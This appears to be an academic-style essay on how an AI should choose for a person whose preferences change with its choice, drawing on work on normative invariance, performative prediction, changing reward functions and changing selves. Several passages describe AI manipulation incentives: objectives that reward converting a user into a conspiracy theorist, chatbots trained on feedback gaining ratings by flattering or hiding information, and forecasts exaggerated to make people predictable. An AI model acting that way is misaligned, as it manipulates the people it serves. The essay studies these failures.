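The Ana who has led life A and the Ana who has led life B both prefer A to B. Those who have led B and C both prefer B to C, and those who have led C and A both prefer C to A. Each Ana's ranking is consistent, but an AI that replaced one life with another whenever the Anas who had led those two lives both preferred the replacement would never stop.

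### Normative invariance

It seems strange for an act to be right, or wrong, only if someone does it. The principle of normative invariance rules this out by requiring that whether an act is right not depend on whether it is done. In the strong version, which Gustafsson (2019) credits to Carlson (1995) in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, an available act's status may not depend on which of the available acts anyone performs.

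Bykvist uses the principle against theories that measure a person's good by whatever preferences they actually turn out to have. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An option is right for a person if its outcome is at least as good for them as that of any alternative.
2. How good an outcome is for them depends on the preferences they actually have.
3. In the career case, those preferences depend on which option they take. So whether an option is right depends on whether they take it.
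4. A theory that is meant to guide action must let people work out, while they are deliberating, which options are right.
5. In this case they would first have to know which option they are going to take.
6. Someone who believes that they will take an option regards the question as settled. Someone who believes that they will not take it no longer regards it as a serious possibility. In both situations, a rational person has nothing left to deliberate about.

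The theory therefore cannot guide anyone in the cases where its verdict shifts. Bykvist claims that a rational person cannot deliberate about an act while holding a prediction about it, but the person can give up the prediction and start deliberating again.

The last premise is disputable. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, points out that philosophers have mostly discussed unhappy predictions, such as a procrastinating professor's prediction that he will not write a review. She turns to happy ones, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. A woman who is sure she will collect her child from school still treats it as something she decides. If her certainty rests on her reasons, she can still go over them, and the prediction seems to do no harm.

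Premise 5 looks even weaker when an AI does the choosing. In Ana's self-reinforcing case, the AI can tell from the table, without predicting its own behaviour, that A would be right if it chose A and that B would be right if it chose B. It lacks only a reason to prefer one acceptable choice to the other, which is a much smaller problem than being unable to deliberate. The self-frustrating case is worse, because the AI can tell just as clearly that whichever option it chose would be wrong.

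### Ways out, and what they cost

One could change Premise 1 so that an option counts as right when it would be at least as good as any other if the person took it. Philosophers call such an option ratifiable. Whether an option is right then no longer depends on what the person actually chooses, because the test already assumes that they take that option. In the self-reinforcing case, both of Ana's lives are ratifiable, so the AI may choose either. In the self-frustrating case, neither is ratifiable, so no option is right. This is Bykvist's main objection, because he thinks the person considering marriage still has some right option.

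Another way out is to judge every alternative by the preferences the person has in the actual world. If Ana ends up in public life, the AI would judge even the quiet life by the tastes of public Ana. Bykvist finds this too insensitive to the person who would have lived the other life. The reason for using preferences was to let the standard follow a person's character, but this proposal keeps the standard fixed even when the character would have been different. It also gives no answer about a child who is never conceived, since that child has no actual preferences.

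One could also accept that A is better relative to the Ana who leads A, and B is better relative to the Ana who leads B. These verdicts are consistent, but Bykvist treats this answer as a last resort because people want to know which life is better for them, not just better relative to one attitude or another. The same objection applies to an AI choosing between the two lives for Ana, since it must arrange one of them.

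The most direct reply is to give up invariance. Bykvist himself argues in *Violations of Normative Invariance* (2007) that an act's status can depend on whether someone performs it without this being in itself paradoxical. Gustafsson explains that the loss may be bearable if morality meets a different requirement, satisfiability: whenever a person has finitely many acts available, at least one of them would not be wrong if the person performed it. People can then still comply with morality, even where an act's status depends on whether they perform it.

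This separates Ana's two cases. In the self-reinforcing case, the AI can follow the instruction by choosing either A or B, even though the instruction violates invariance. In the self-frustrating case, the AI violates the instruction whatever it does. Giving up invariance therefore helps only with the self-reinforcing case.

Gustafsson argues that satisfiability is violated even by objective act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative would have a better outcome. Suppose you will become an investment banker because you are selfish, and you will do little good with the money. You would do more good as a voluntary worker, so banking is wrong. But if you had chosen voluntary work, you would have been more altruistic to begin with, and you would have done even more good as a banker. So voluntary work would have been wrong too. Gustafsson assigns the outcomes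 values of 1 for the selfish banker, 2 for the volunteer and 3 for the altruistic banker.

The choice in this example shows what sort of person would have made it, but does not cause the altruism. The standard of value also stays fixed, whereas the two Anas judge by different standards. The example depends on contested assumptions about which alternative possibilities are closest to each other. If the example works, though, theories that aren't based on preferences can also be self-frustrating, so replacing Ana's ratings with an objective measure might not remove the problem.

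### An AI that predicts its own choice

Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, examine a problem related to Bykvist's, but about what an agent believes it will do rather than what it actually does. They use "ought" in a subjective sense, so what you ought to do depends on your beliefs. If a delicious hors d'oeuvre contains botulism and you have no idea, you subjectively ought to eat it. Some theories of this ought imply what they call Decision Dependence, which means that what you expect to do can sometimes change what you ought to do.

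An AI could run into this if it treated Ana's later ratings as facts to be forecast. Suppose it assigns probability p to choosing A and uses p to weight the rows of the table. In the self-reinforcing case, it expects Ana to rate A at 6p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 5p, and B at 2p + 9(1 − p), or 9 − 7p. The two are equal when p is 2/3. A has the higher expected rating if p is above 2/3, and B does if p is below it. An AI that kept updating p on its own conclusions would become certain that it would choose whichever option was ahead at the start, even if that option was ahead only because of the AI's initial estimate of p.

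In the self-frustrating case, the expected ratings are 7 − 4p for A and 3 + 4p for B. The more the AI expects to choose A, the better B looks, and vice versa. Its reasoning can settle only at p = 1/2, where it expects Ana to rate both lives at 5. But she would rate either life at 3 if she led it. The 5 is the average of that 3 and the 7 she would give the same life if she led the other one.

The AI can avoid this mistake by scoring A with the ratings Ana would have after A, and B with the ratings she would have after B. It then doesn't need to estimate its own behaviour, but it must again compare 6 with 9, or 3 with 3, across two different people.

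Decision theorists disagree about whether the dependence on one's own beliefs is a defect. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* describes it as a natural result of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would cause, and uses it to defend that theory against a dilemma posed by Adam Elga.

### Announced estimates

An AI can also change Ana just by telling her what it has found. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they aim to predict. In its opening example, a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper also mentions recommendations, which shape people's preferences and therefore what they consume.

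The theory distinguishes two goals for such a prediction. Let L(x, y) be the average loss, or error, of estimate y when people respond to an announcement of x.

- An estimate x is **stable** if L(x, x) is no greater than L(x, y) for any y. Once people have responded to x, no other estimate fits them better.
- An estimate x is **optimal** if L(x, x) is no greater than L(y, y) for any y. No other estimate would have done better after people had responded to that other estimate.

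A stable estimate is a fixed point, meaning that re-estimating returns the same answer. The AI can look for one by announcing an estimate, observing the response, fitting a new estimate to that response, and repeating. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the strength of Ana's preference for public life equals 2 plus e times the latest announced estimate, where e measures how strongly the announcement affects her. Before any announcement, her preference is 2. If e is 0.5 and the AI announces 2, her preference rises to 3, so announcing the estimate has made it wrong. The AI then announces 3, her preference rises to 3.5, and so on.

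| Effect of the announcement (e) | Successive estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 ... | approaches 4 |
| 1.2 | 2, 4.4, 7.28, 10.74 ... | grows without limit |
| −1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 ... | alternates forever |

The stable estimate x satisfies x = 2 + ex, so x = 2/(1 − e) unless e is 1. When e is 0.5, the stable estimate is 4. Each re-estimate multiplies the distance from the stable estimate by e, so the estimates approach it only when e is between −1 and 1. When e is 1.2, the stable estimate is −10, but an AI that starts at any other value moves further from it with each re-estimate.

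Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Three quantities matter:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the distribution of outcomes can move when the estimate moves by one unit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the estimate or the outcome changes.
- γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards as the estimate moves away from the best one.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, repeated re-estimation converges to a single stable estimate from any starting point. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1, as in Ana's example. None of the conditions can be dropped. If the loss does not curve, for instance, re-estimation can jump between two extremes forever, even if people barely respond to the announcement.

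A bounded scale changes the outcome in Ana's runaway case. If the estimate and her preference must both lie between 0 and 10, then at e = 1.2 the estimates climb to 10 and stay there. Re-estimating will keep confirming this stable result, but Ana's preference has risen to 10 from only 2 before any announcement.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a modified method that penalises large jumps between successive estimates. For Ana, that could mean moving only halfway to each new estimate. This helps the estimates settle in some cases where full steps overshoot. At e = −1.2, full steps produce wider and wider swings, while half steps settle near 0.91. At e = 1.2 on an unbounded scale, the estimates still diverge with half steps, but more slowly.

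### When no stable estimate exists

*Performative Prediction* contains an example similar to Ana's self-frustrating case. An outcome is 0 whenever the estimate is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. No estimate is stable, and re-estimating repeatedly gives 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. Similarly, if the AI announces that Ana wants A and arranges it, she wants B, and if it then switches to B, she wants A again. In the self-reinforcing case, both "Ana wants A" and "Ana wants B" are stable.

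No stable estimate exists here because the response jumps. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable estimate exists whenever the possible estimates form a closed and bounded range, outcomes respond without jumps, and the loss is continuous and convex. This suggests the AI might help Ana by offering something between the two lives. Suppose it can give her any share of public life from 0 to 1, and the share she would want falls smoothly as the share she has rises. Then at some share she wants exactly what she has. Tossing a coin between A and B does not achieve this, because she still ends up wholly in one life and wishes for the other.

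The theory assumes that people's response depends only on the current estimate, so the same announcement must produce the same distribution of outcomes whenever the AI makes it. But ten years of public life could change Ana so much that she would respond differently if the AI announced its first estimate again. Her response would then depend on her whole history, and the convergence result would not directly apply. Similarly, presenting arguments in different orders can cause drift inside a model of her.

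People who know about the procedure may also respond strategically. The same paper simulates loan applicants who change features such as their number of credit lines to look creditworthy, while their actual tendency to default stays the same. Ana could likewise exaggerate her love of quiet. Re-estimation may settle down in such cases too, if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to the estimate. But an AI that sees only Ana's behaviour will find it hard to tell whether her preference has changed or she is just acting as if it has.

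### Why a stable estimate need not be a good one

At e = 0.5, the stable estimate of 4 is perfectly accurate and therefore optimal by squared error, yet half of Ana's final preference comes from the announcement. At e = 0.9, the stable estimate is 20, of which 18 comes from the announcement. Both estimates have zero loss because the loss measures only the gap between an estimate and the preference it produces, not what Ana wanted beforehand or whether the change did her any good. An AI could also pass this test with either of the lives Ana could lead in the self-reinforcing case.

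When the outcome is partly random, a stable estimate may not be the best even by the AI's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable solutions can be far from optimal and develops methods that aim at the optimum directly. The gap is small when people respond weakly. The 2020 paper shows that the distance between any stable estimate and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the outcome. This bound requires a loss that curves upwards, and it loosens as ε grows.

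The optimum has a worse defect for anyone who wants to learn what a person prefers, because it can misstate the probability of the outcome it influences. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A forecast of 0.75 is stable, since the coin then lands heads exactly 75% of the time, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimum is a forecast of about 0.83, which has a lower average squared error of about 0.1833 even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The error is lower because the exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from an even chance, which makes it easier to predict.

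If Ana's daily choice between company and solitude worked like the coin, an AI that minimised its average error would do best by overstating her preference and making her more predictable. Keeping the estimate secret would remove the effect of announcing it, so an estimate of 2 could remain true. But the estimate is useful to Ana only if the AI eventually acts on it, and she can then learn a good deal about it from the life the AI gives her.

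## Whose preferences count: the person before, during or after the change

An AI that acts on its estimate of what Ana wants will probably change her, so it needs a rule for which of her preferences to satisfy. It could use the ones she has today, the ones she ends up with, or some average of the two. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight such rules and finds fault with all of them.

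### A reward function that can change

Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, the state of the world changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and a reward function scores the step. In the standard version, the reward function never changes, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score.

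Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. If s now stands for the state of the world rather than of the person, and a for the AI's action, the model specifies the probability

T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a).

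An action therefore affects both the world and the person who rates it. They call this a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP.

If one policy scores best on the ratings of every possible version of the person, the AI can follow it. Otherwise the case is "normatively ambiguous". The model contains every version's rating of every step but no rule for deciding which ratings count, so the designer has to add one.

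Carroll and colleagues test their candidate rules on small examples. In one, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates the same two steps at 100 and −100, respectively.

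In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He will try only if the AI encourages him, and if he becomes a poet he will hate it. In a third example, a recommender system can show a reader news or clickbait. Clickbait pleases the reader at first but later leaves them disillusioned with everything the system recommends.

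### The eight objectives

The table shows what an AI would do under each objective, if Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time Reward | At each step, the person at that step | Conspiracies | Left alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final Reward | The person at the end, for every step | Conspiracies | Poet until the last step | News |
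| Initial Reward | The person at the start, for every step | Left alone | Poet | Clickbait |
| Natural Shifts Reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the AI | Left alone | Poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained RT Reward | As Real-time Reward, but the AI may not alter how the person changes | Left alone | Left alone | News |
| Myopic Reward | The person now, for the next step only | Left alone | Poet | Clickbait |
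| Privileged Reward | One version that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may prefer inaction | Left alone | Left alone | News |

Real-time Reward lets the person who lives through each moment rate it, which sounds fair but can reward the AI for changing that person. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over two steps, the conspiracy theories earn 0, so the AI leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change that the AI can cause but not undo. If the person's average rating after the change would be higher than any average available without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy makes the change. They think Real-time Reward is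 the closest match to recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

Final Reward gives the AI even more freedom, because the person's preferences before the change don't count. Converting Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, since conspiracist Bob rates it 100 in retrospect, while natural Bob would have rated inaction only 10. The AI keeps Derek writing poetry until the last step and then stops, apparently so that he ends up ambitious and rates his years as a poet highly. Carroll and colleagues say Final Reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can earn a better rating by answering well, but also by flattering the reader or hiding information.

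These two objectives share the weakness of the rule E(s(a)), which scores an act by the preferences it produces. The obvious remedy is to score everything by the person's initial preferences, as E(s) does. Carroll and colleagues show that an AI under Initial Reward can still have reason to influence people, even though it gains nothing from making them easier to please later. If Bob is already a conspiracist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and if he recovers by chance it will convert him again. In Derek's case, the AI makes him a poet because he initially wants that, but the new Derek rates every further step at −10. His misery is a side effect that the AI has no reason to avoid.

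Privileged Reward replaces the initial person's preferences with those of whichever version of the person the designer considers right. Carroll and colleagues put CEV in this category. They don't object if the chosen version leads to good behaviour, but choosing it is hard, and the AI may still turn the actual person into someone unlike it. A properly extrapolated Derek would at least know how unhappy he would be as a poet. He might still want that life, as people with serious ambitions sometimes do, and the actual Derek would then have to live it.

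Natural Shifts Reward uses the preferences people would have had at each point if the AI had done nothing, so it doesn't hold them to their initial preferences. But without the AI, Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry, so these preferences also favor his becoming a poet. Constrained RT Reward adds a ban on influence and handles all three examples acceptably. However, it makes the AI do nothing in most of the paper's examples, and the AI could not help people develop better than they would have on their own, which is the whole purpose of a good teacher or therapist.

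Myopic Reward tries to remove the incentive to influence preferences by making the AI ignore the future. This protects Bob, because converting him lowers reward by 100 now and raises it only later. But the AI also ignores the reader's later disillusionment, so it serves clickbait. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason. A longer period can reveal the harms of influence, but it also gives the AI time to attempt more kinds of influence and benefit from them.

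Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable only if every version of the person expects it to go at least as well as inaction. Among these policies, the AI picks one that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another. Conspiracist Bob's approval is therefore not enough for the AI to convert Bob, because natural Bob objects. But a conspiracist Bob who merely might exist can also block any policy that would be good only for natural Bob.

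ParetoUD allows influence when all the selves agree. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he always falls one short of his target. The AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and he then drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers this to inaction, so ParetoUD recommends it, even though he ends up anxious and rates his two units at −5. Carroll and colleagues mark the outcome as hard to assess.

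### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no simple solution. Designers would have to choose between an AI that often does nothing and one that relies on contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

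A failure on a toy example with chosen numbers proves only that an objective can fail. Their stronger argument compares Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates nudges when she is tired, but once energised she approves of them, even for times when she is tired. The ratings and transitions are the same as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. If they are right, no rule based only on the numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

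One can reply that the numbers leave out whatever distinguishes the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from real people. Extrapolation might supply some of it. Conspiracist Bob presumably has false beliefs, and if the AI corrected them in its model of him, his ratings would change and no longer match Diana's. Correcting false beliefs would not help with Ana, who already knows the facts.

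The result depends on several assumptions. The AI knows every reward function and how each can change, which makes its task easier than in reality and strengthens the negative conclusion. There must also be an inaction policy for comparison. Every objective except ParetoUD is a sum of scores over time, and ParetoUD uses such a sum for each version of the person. The only selves considered are ones that some policy could bring about. An extrapolated self with perfect knowledge usually could not be brought about, so Privileged Reward can use it only as an outside standard. Adding it to ParetoUD would only give one more version the power to object.

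The model also cannot directly represent a meta-preference such as "I don't want anyone to change me like that", because its reward functions rate actions and states but not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later versions should include such preferences.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, adopt the idea of a changing preference state but think the 2024 model is too simple. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values, and keep beliefs separate from all four. They also separate the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how it frames options, because designers and institutions control the design. They treat influence as normal and unavoidable. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, so the AI would probably often do nothing. Carroll and colleagues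 had already conceded this, but Charlie's case shows that inaction is not always the answer.

Instead of the eight objectives, Kanwal and Tran would have the AI maximise an estimate of the person's well-being within limits. One limit caps the total conflict between the layers over time, and another caps the dissatisfaction the person would feel looking back from their final state. An AI could meet both by converting Bob thoroughly enough, since he would then have few conflicts and no regrets. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on how far the AI may shift a person's preferences and beliefs, and nearly all of Bob's protection would have to come from these. Their proposal is an untested sketch, so it is hard to tell how tight the limits would need to be.

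### Averaging Ana's selves

Hardly anyone sides with the conspiracist in Bob's case, but Ana's is harder to judge. In the self-reinforcing version, she will rate the quiet life (A) at 6 if she leads it, and the public career (B) at 9 if she leads that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that today she rates A at 8 and B at 4. The AI chooses A if it uses her present ratings, but it chooses B, by 9 to 6, if it uses the rating she would give each life while leading it.

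ParetoUD would not settle the matter, because the AI would leave Ana in whichever life she would lead if it did not act. Her present self would object to being moved from the quiet life to the career, and the Ana who would lead the career would object to being moved from it to the quiet life.

A compromise is to take a weighted average of the ratings, with weight w on the later self and 1 − w on the present one. A then scores 8(1 − w) + 6w, or 8 − 2w, and B scores 4(1 − w) + 9w, or 4 + 5w.

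| Weight of the later self | Quiet life (A) | Career (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 4/7 | 6.86 | 6.86 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 |

With equal weights the AI chooses A, and it switches to B once the later self's weight passes 4/7.

Pettigrew defends a method of this kind for people deciding about their own lives. His example closest to Ana is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She now values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so conservation work, which leaves her some freedom, would suit her, and police work would frustrate her. But joining the police would probably make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now. Pettigrew rejects the idea that her values do not really change, and the idea that there is one correct set of values for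 her to consult.

Instead, she should use her current beliefs to estimate how likely each outcome is, and value it by a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities. A self's utility for an outcome is a number for how much that self values it. Dividing the outcomes more or less finely can change the result, so Pettigrew wants each outcome to specify everything that any of her selves cares about.

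According to *Choosing for changing selves I*, selves who do not exist yet should get some weight because they will have to live with the decision, which gives the person something like a moral duty to them. The present self may count for a bit more. Past selves may also have a claim if they made sacrifices that put the person where they are now. On Ana's numbers, even equal weights for her present and later selves favour the quiet life, so giving her present self slightly more weight would not change the choice.

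There are good reasons not to give the later self's preferences all the weight. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love the child so much that she would not exchange them for any other. She would then be sincerely glad she hadn't waited, but that seems a poor reason to conceive now.

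Averaging can also break a tie in self-frustrating cases. Pettigrew's example is Cheragh, whose novel would meet her present literary standards but not the higher ones she would acquire by writing it. She will regret whichever choice she makes. Ana has the same problem in her self-frustrating case, where she would rate either life at 3 once she led it. But if her present self rates A at 8 and the other life at 4, A has the higher average as long as her present self gets some weight. The later Ana would still wish she had the career, so averaging gives the AI an answer but doesn't remove her dissatisfaction.

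The same approach can apply to people who steer others. On one test, a nudge is legitimate if the nudged person will judge it so. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew discusses the problem that people sometimes approve afterwards only because the nudge changed their values. He looks for an alternative test based on his aggregate account, in which the changed self is one of several selves whose values count.

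This reduces the AI's incentive to change people but does not remove it. In the earlier example of Ann's field, she rates a wood at 6, while the AI's campaign could raise her rating of a car park from 1 to 10. With weight w on the later Ann's rating, the campaign scores 1 + 9w, which beats the wood only if w is more than 5/9. But if the campaign could raise her rating of the car park to 100, any weight above about 0.05 would be enough. A small weight on later ratings therefore protects Ann only if there is a limit on how high those ratings can go.

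### Ratings on different scales

Setting the limit requires comparing the ratings that different selves give, and it is unclear what makes those ratings comparable. Suppose the Ana who leads a public life uses a scale half as large, and rates A at 0.5 and B at 4.5 rather than at 1 and 9. She still prefers B and would make the same choices between gambles. But if the AI judges each life by the self it produces, it now compares the other Ana's 6 for A with this Ana's 4.5 for B, and chooses A instead of B even though none of Ana's preferences have changed.

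Carroll and colleagues use this problem to answer the claim that Real-time Reward must be right about Bob. One could say that if natural Bob really hates the prospect of a life of conspiracy theories, he should score his conversion far below −100, low enough to outweigh all the later gains. But conspiracist Bob could raise his own numbers in response, and neither would have any reason to stop. The total is meaningful only if something other than each self's wish to win sets the scales.

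A common way to set a scale for each self's preferences is to give that self's best possible outcome a 1 and its worst a 0. Voorhoeve uses this method in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* to measure how far an outcome satisfies someone's preferences. Any other outcome gets the number p if the person would be indifferent between it and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst.

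If A and B were the only possible lives for Ana, both her present self and the quiet Ana would rate A at 1 and B at 0, and the Ana with a public career would do the reverse. Judging each life by the self it produces would then give a tie at 1, and the weighted average would favour A unless the later self had all the weight. The new scale alone has moved the switch from 4/7 to 1. The method also prevents a rating of 100 for a car park, but it assumes that every self gets equally much from its favourite outcome, so a self with one mild wish counts for as much as a self with a consuming passion.

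Voorhoeve thinks a common scale would leave a deeper problem unsolved. He distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while the person's tastes and values stay fixed, from extended preferences, which also rank the tastes and values themselves. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's values. As an artist, Paul rates his present life at 0.8 and the banker's life at 0.3, because he would hate to stop caring about art. As a banker, he would rate the banker's life at 1.

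If we rate Paul's life by the values he holds at each time, becoming a banker improves it from 0.8 to 1. This ignores the interest he has, before the change, in remaining someone who cares about art. If we rate both lives by his original values, the change is a loss from 0.8 to 0.3. But then turning him back into an artist after he has become a banker would count as a benefit, even though it would go against all his new values. Neither method seems right to Voorhoeve, even though he assumes that Paul changed without coercion and with his thinking intact.

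He thinks averages combine the two faults. Suppose Paul has an artist's values for 30 years and then a banker's for 10. If each self's weight depends on how long it lasts, evening classes in art appreciation could count as good for the banker, who sees no value in them. This difficulty arises when a person's standard for judging what is good changes along with their tastes. A woman who cares only about pleasure may plan a birthday dinner of fish and find on the day that she would rather have steak. Her change of taste causes no such difficulty, because she still judges both dinners by the pleasure they would give her.

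Voorhoeve's argument is about the preferences people would have after ideal deliberation with full information, so it also applies to extrapolated preferences. He suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure, success in one's main projects, and conditions that let people keep or develop the values they want. An AI could not raise its score on this list just by making someone easier to please. But the list would replace extrapolation as the final standard, and someone would have to decide how much each item counts.

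### A pill for a happy man

Voorhoeve sets aside changes that people undergo against their will. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whose account of welfare Voorhoeve criticises, offers a thought experiment that comes closer to such changes. Arneson imagines himself married to Sam, attached to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would instantly replace all these desires with ones that are easier to satisfy, such as the desire to watch television. In a variation, he would happily spend his days reading about science and abandon everyone he loved. His beliefs would be accurate, and his life, already happy, would become even better by every measure of satisfaction. Suppose someone forces him to take the pill.

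If his welfare is just his lifetime satisfaction, the pill benefits him. The case against this is that, by the attitudes he has before anyone gives him the pill, he loses nearly everything that matters to him. He approves of the change afterward, but only because the pill gave him new attitudes. If nobody gives him the pill, he never has those attitudes, and leaving them unsatisfied wrongs no one. On this view, we have reason to satisfy the preferences people have, but not to create new ones just to satisfy them.

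Parfit has a similar example with less at stake. Someone gives you an addictive drug, and every morning after that you wake up with a very strong desire for another dose, which you always get. The drug gives no pleasure, and the desire causes no pain as long as you satisfy it in time. A theory that adds up satisfied desires counts every morning as a gain, and the sum could easily outweigh your wish not to be an addict. An AI under Real-time Reward would add up the gains in the same way if it treated each dose as a reward.

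People are sometimes wrong about what is good for them, as when they ignore back pain that they will have later. The man who refuses the pill could also be called wrong, but his case is different because he neglects only attitudes that he will never have if he is left alone.

Others would explain the wrong by saying that manipulating people is always wrong, or that violating consent undermines trust and usually leads to worse results. Both explanations are plausible, but both are compatible with the pill being good for the man. A personal duty not to manipulate him would not by itself give anyone a reason to stop a third party from doing it. If his old and new attitudes are instead too different to compare, there seems to be no reason to protect him from the pill either. Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the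 friend's sake.

The principle against creating preferences must also specify which preferences count. If it counts only preferences that will exist whatever happens, Ana's present preference for the quiet life settles her choice. If it counts the preferences that will actually exist, Ana can still favour whichever life she ends up leading, so the principle may leave her choice unsettled.

Another objection is that the man who wakes up after taking the pill is no longer the same person, because he has the old memories but not the old loves, aims or character. Taking the pill would then resemble killing one person and replacing him with a happier one. That would explain why it seems so bad, but it would also make the pill harder to treat as a question about one man's welfare, since one person is harmed and another benefits. On a less extreme version of the objection, identity comes in degrees,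 and the pill benefits the original person only if the gain in satisfaction outweighs the loss of identity.

The pill could instead remove only the man's love for Sam and leave his memory, intelligence and personality alone. People fall out of love without becoming someone else, but it would still seem wrong to do this to him. Identity can therefore explain part of the loss, but probably not all of it.

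The appeal to his original attitudes also relies on the rule that we should treat people as they would want us to treat them. This rule is less clear than it looks. He objects to the pill beforehand and is glad of it afterwards, so we have to decide when his wishes count. If we count only his wishes at the moment of the decision, we ignore changes of mind that he will certainly have whatever we do. If we count the wishes he would have over his life if we did nothing, we have no reason to stop him from swallowing the pill by mistake, because he would then be happy with it for the rest of his life.

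## Influence as a difference from what would have happened without the AI

If Ana has used an AI assistant for the past year and likes public life more than she did a year ago, the assistant may have influenced her, but she may also have changed for other reasons. One definition of influence therefore compares her preferences with those she would have had without the AI. Under this definition, influence is the distance between her preferences under the AI's policy and the preferences she would have had at the same time under another policy, called the baseline.

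Let π be the AI's policy, π₀ the baseline policy and θ_t Ana's preferences at time t. The influence at time t is

d(θ_t under π, θ_t under π₀),

where d is some measure of distance. Designers have to choose the measure, the baseline and the period they compare. They don't have to decide which preferences are good for Ana, and this is probably the definition's main attraction. It also gives a sensible answer when an AI stops someone from changing. If Ana would have tired of public life and the AI keeps her keen on it, her preferences look the same as before, but the AI has influenced her.

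Nobody knows exactly how Ana would have developed, so the comparison has to use probabilities. In the DR-MDP, a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the different ways their preferences might develop, compared with an AI that does nothing. Nearly any useful AI would meet this definition, so a practical version has to measure how much the AI influences people.

### Estimating how people would have changed

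*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do this for systems that choose what people see online. In its model, a user's preferences and each item of content are lists of numbers, and multiplying the two lists gives the user's engagement with the item. At each step the recommender shows a slate of items, the user picks one, and the user's preferences may then shift.

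The method forecasts these shifts before anyone deploys a new recommender:

1. Collect records of past slates and the choices users made from them.
2. Train a neural network to guess a user's next preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the training combines each guess with an assumed rule for how people choose, and checks the predicted choice against the actual one.
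3. Let the new recommender produce a slate, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history, and repeat.
4. Run many such simulations to estimate where users' preferences will go.

Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is how preferences would evolve if users had access to all content and could process it. No such users exist, so they instead use a recommender that picks items at random and treat the resulting preference changes as "natural" shifts. They also use a cruder baseline in which the user's initial preferences never change.

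The distance measure compares the engagement a user's chosen items actually produced with the engagement the same items would have produced under the baseline preferences. The distance is large if the user now loves content they would have disliked under the baseline preferences. The measure can miss some changes because it treats two versions of a person as the same if they value the chosen items equally, even if they disagree about everything else.

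A recommender is normally rewarded only for engagement under the user's current preferences. The penalised version also scores the chosen items by the user's initial and natural preferences, and the experiments gave all three scores equal weight. If the recommender gets a user to like something they would dislike under their initial and natural preferences, the first score rises but the other two fall.

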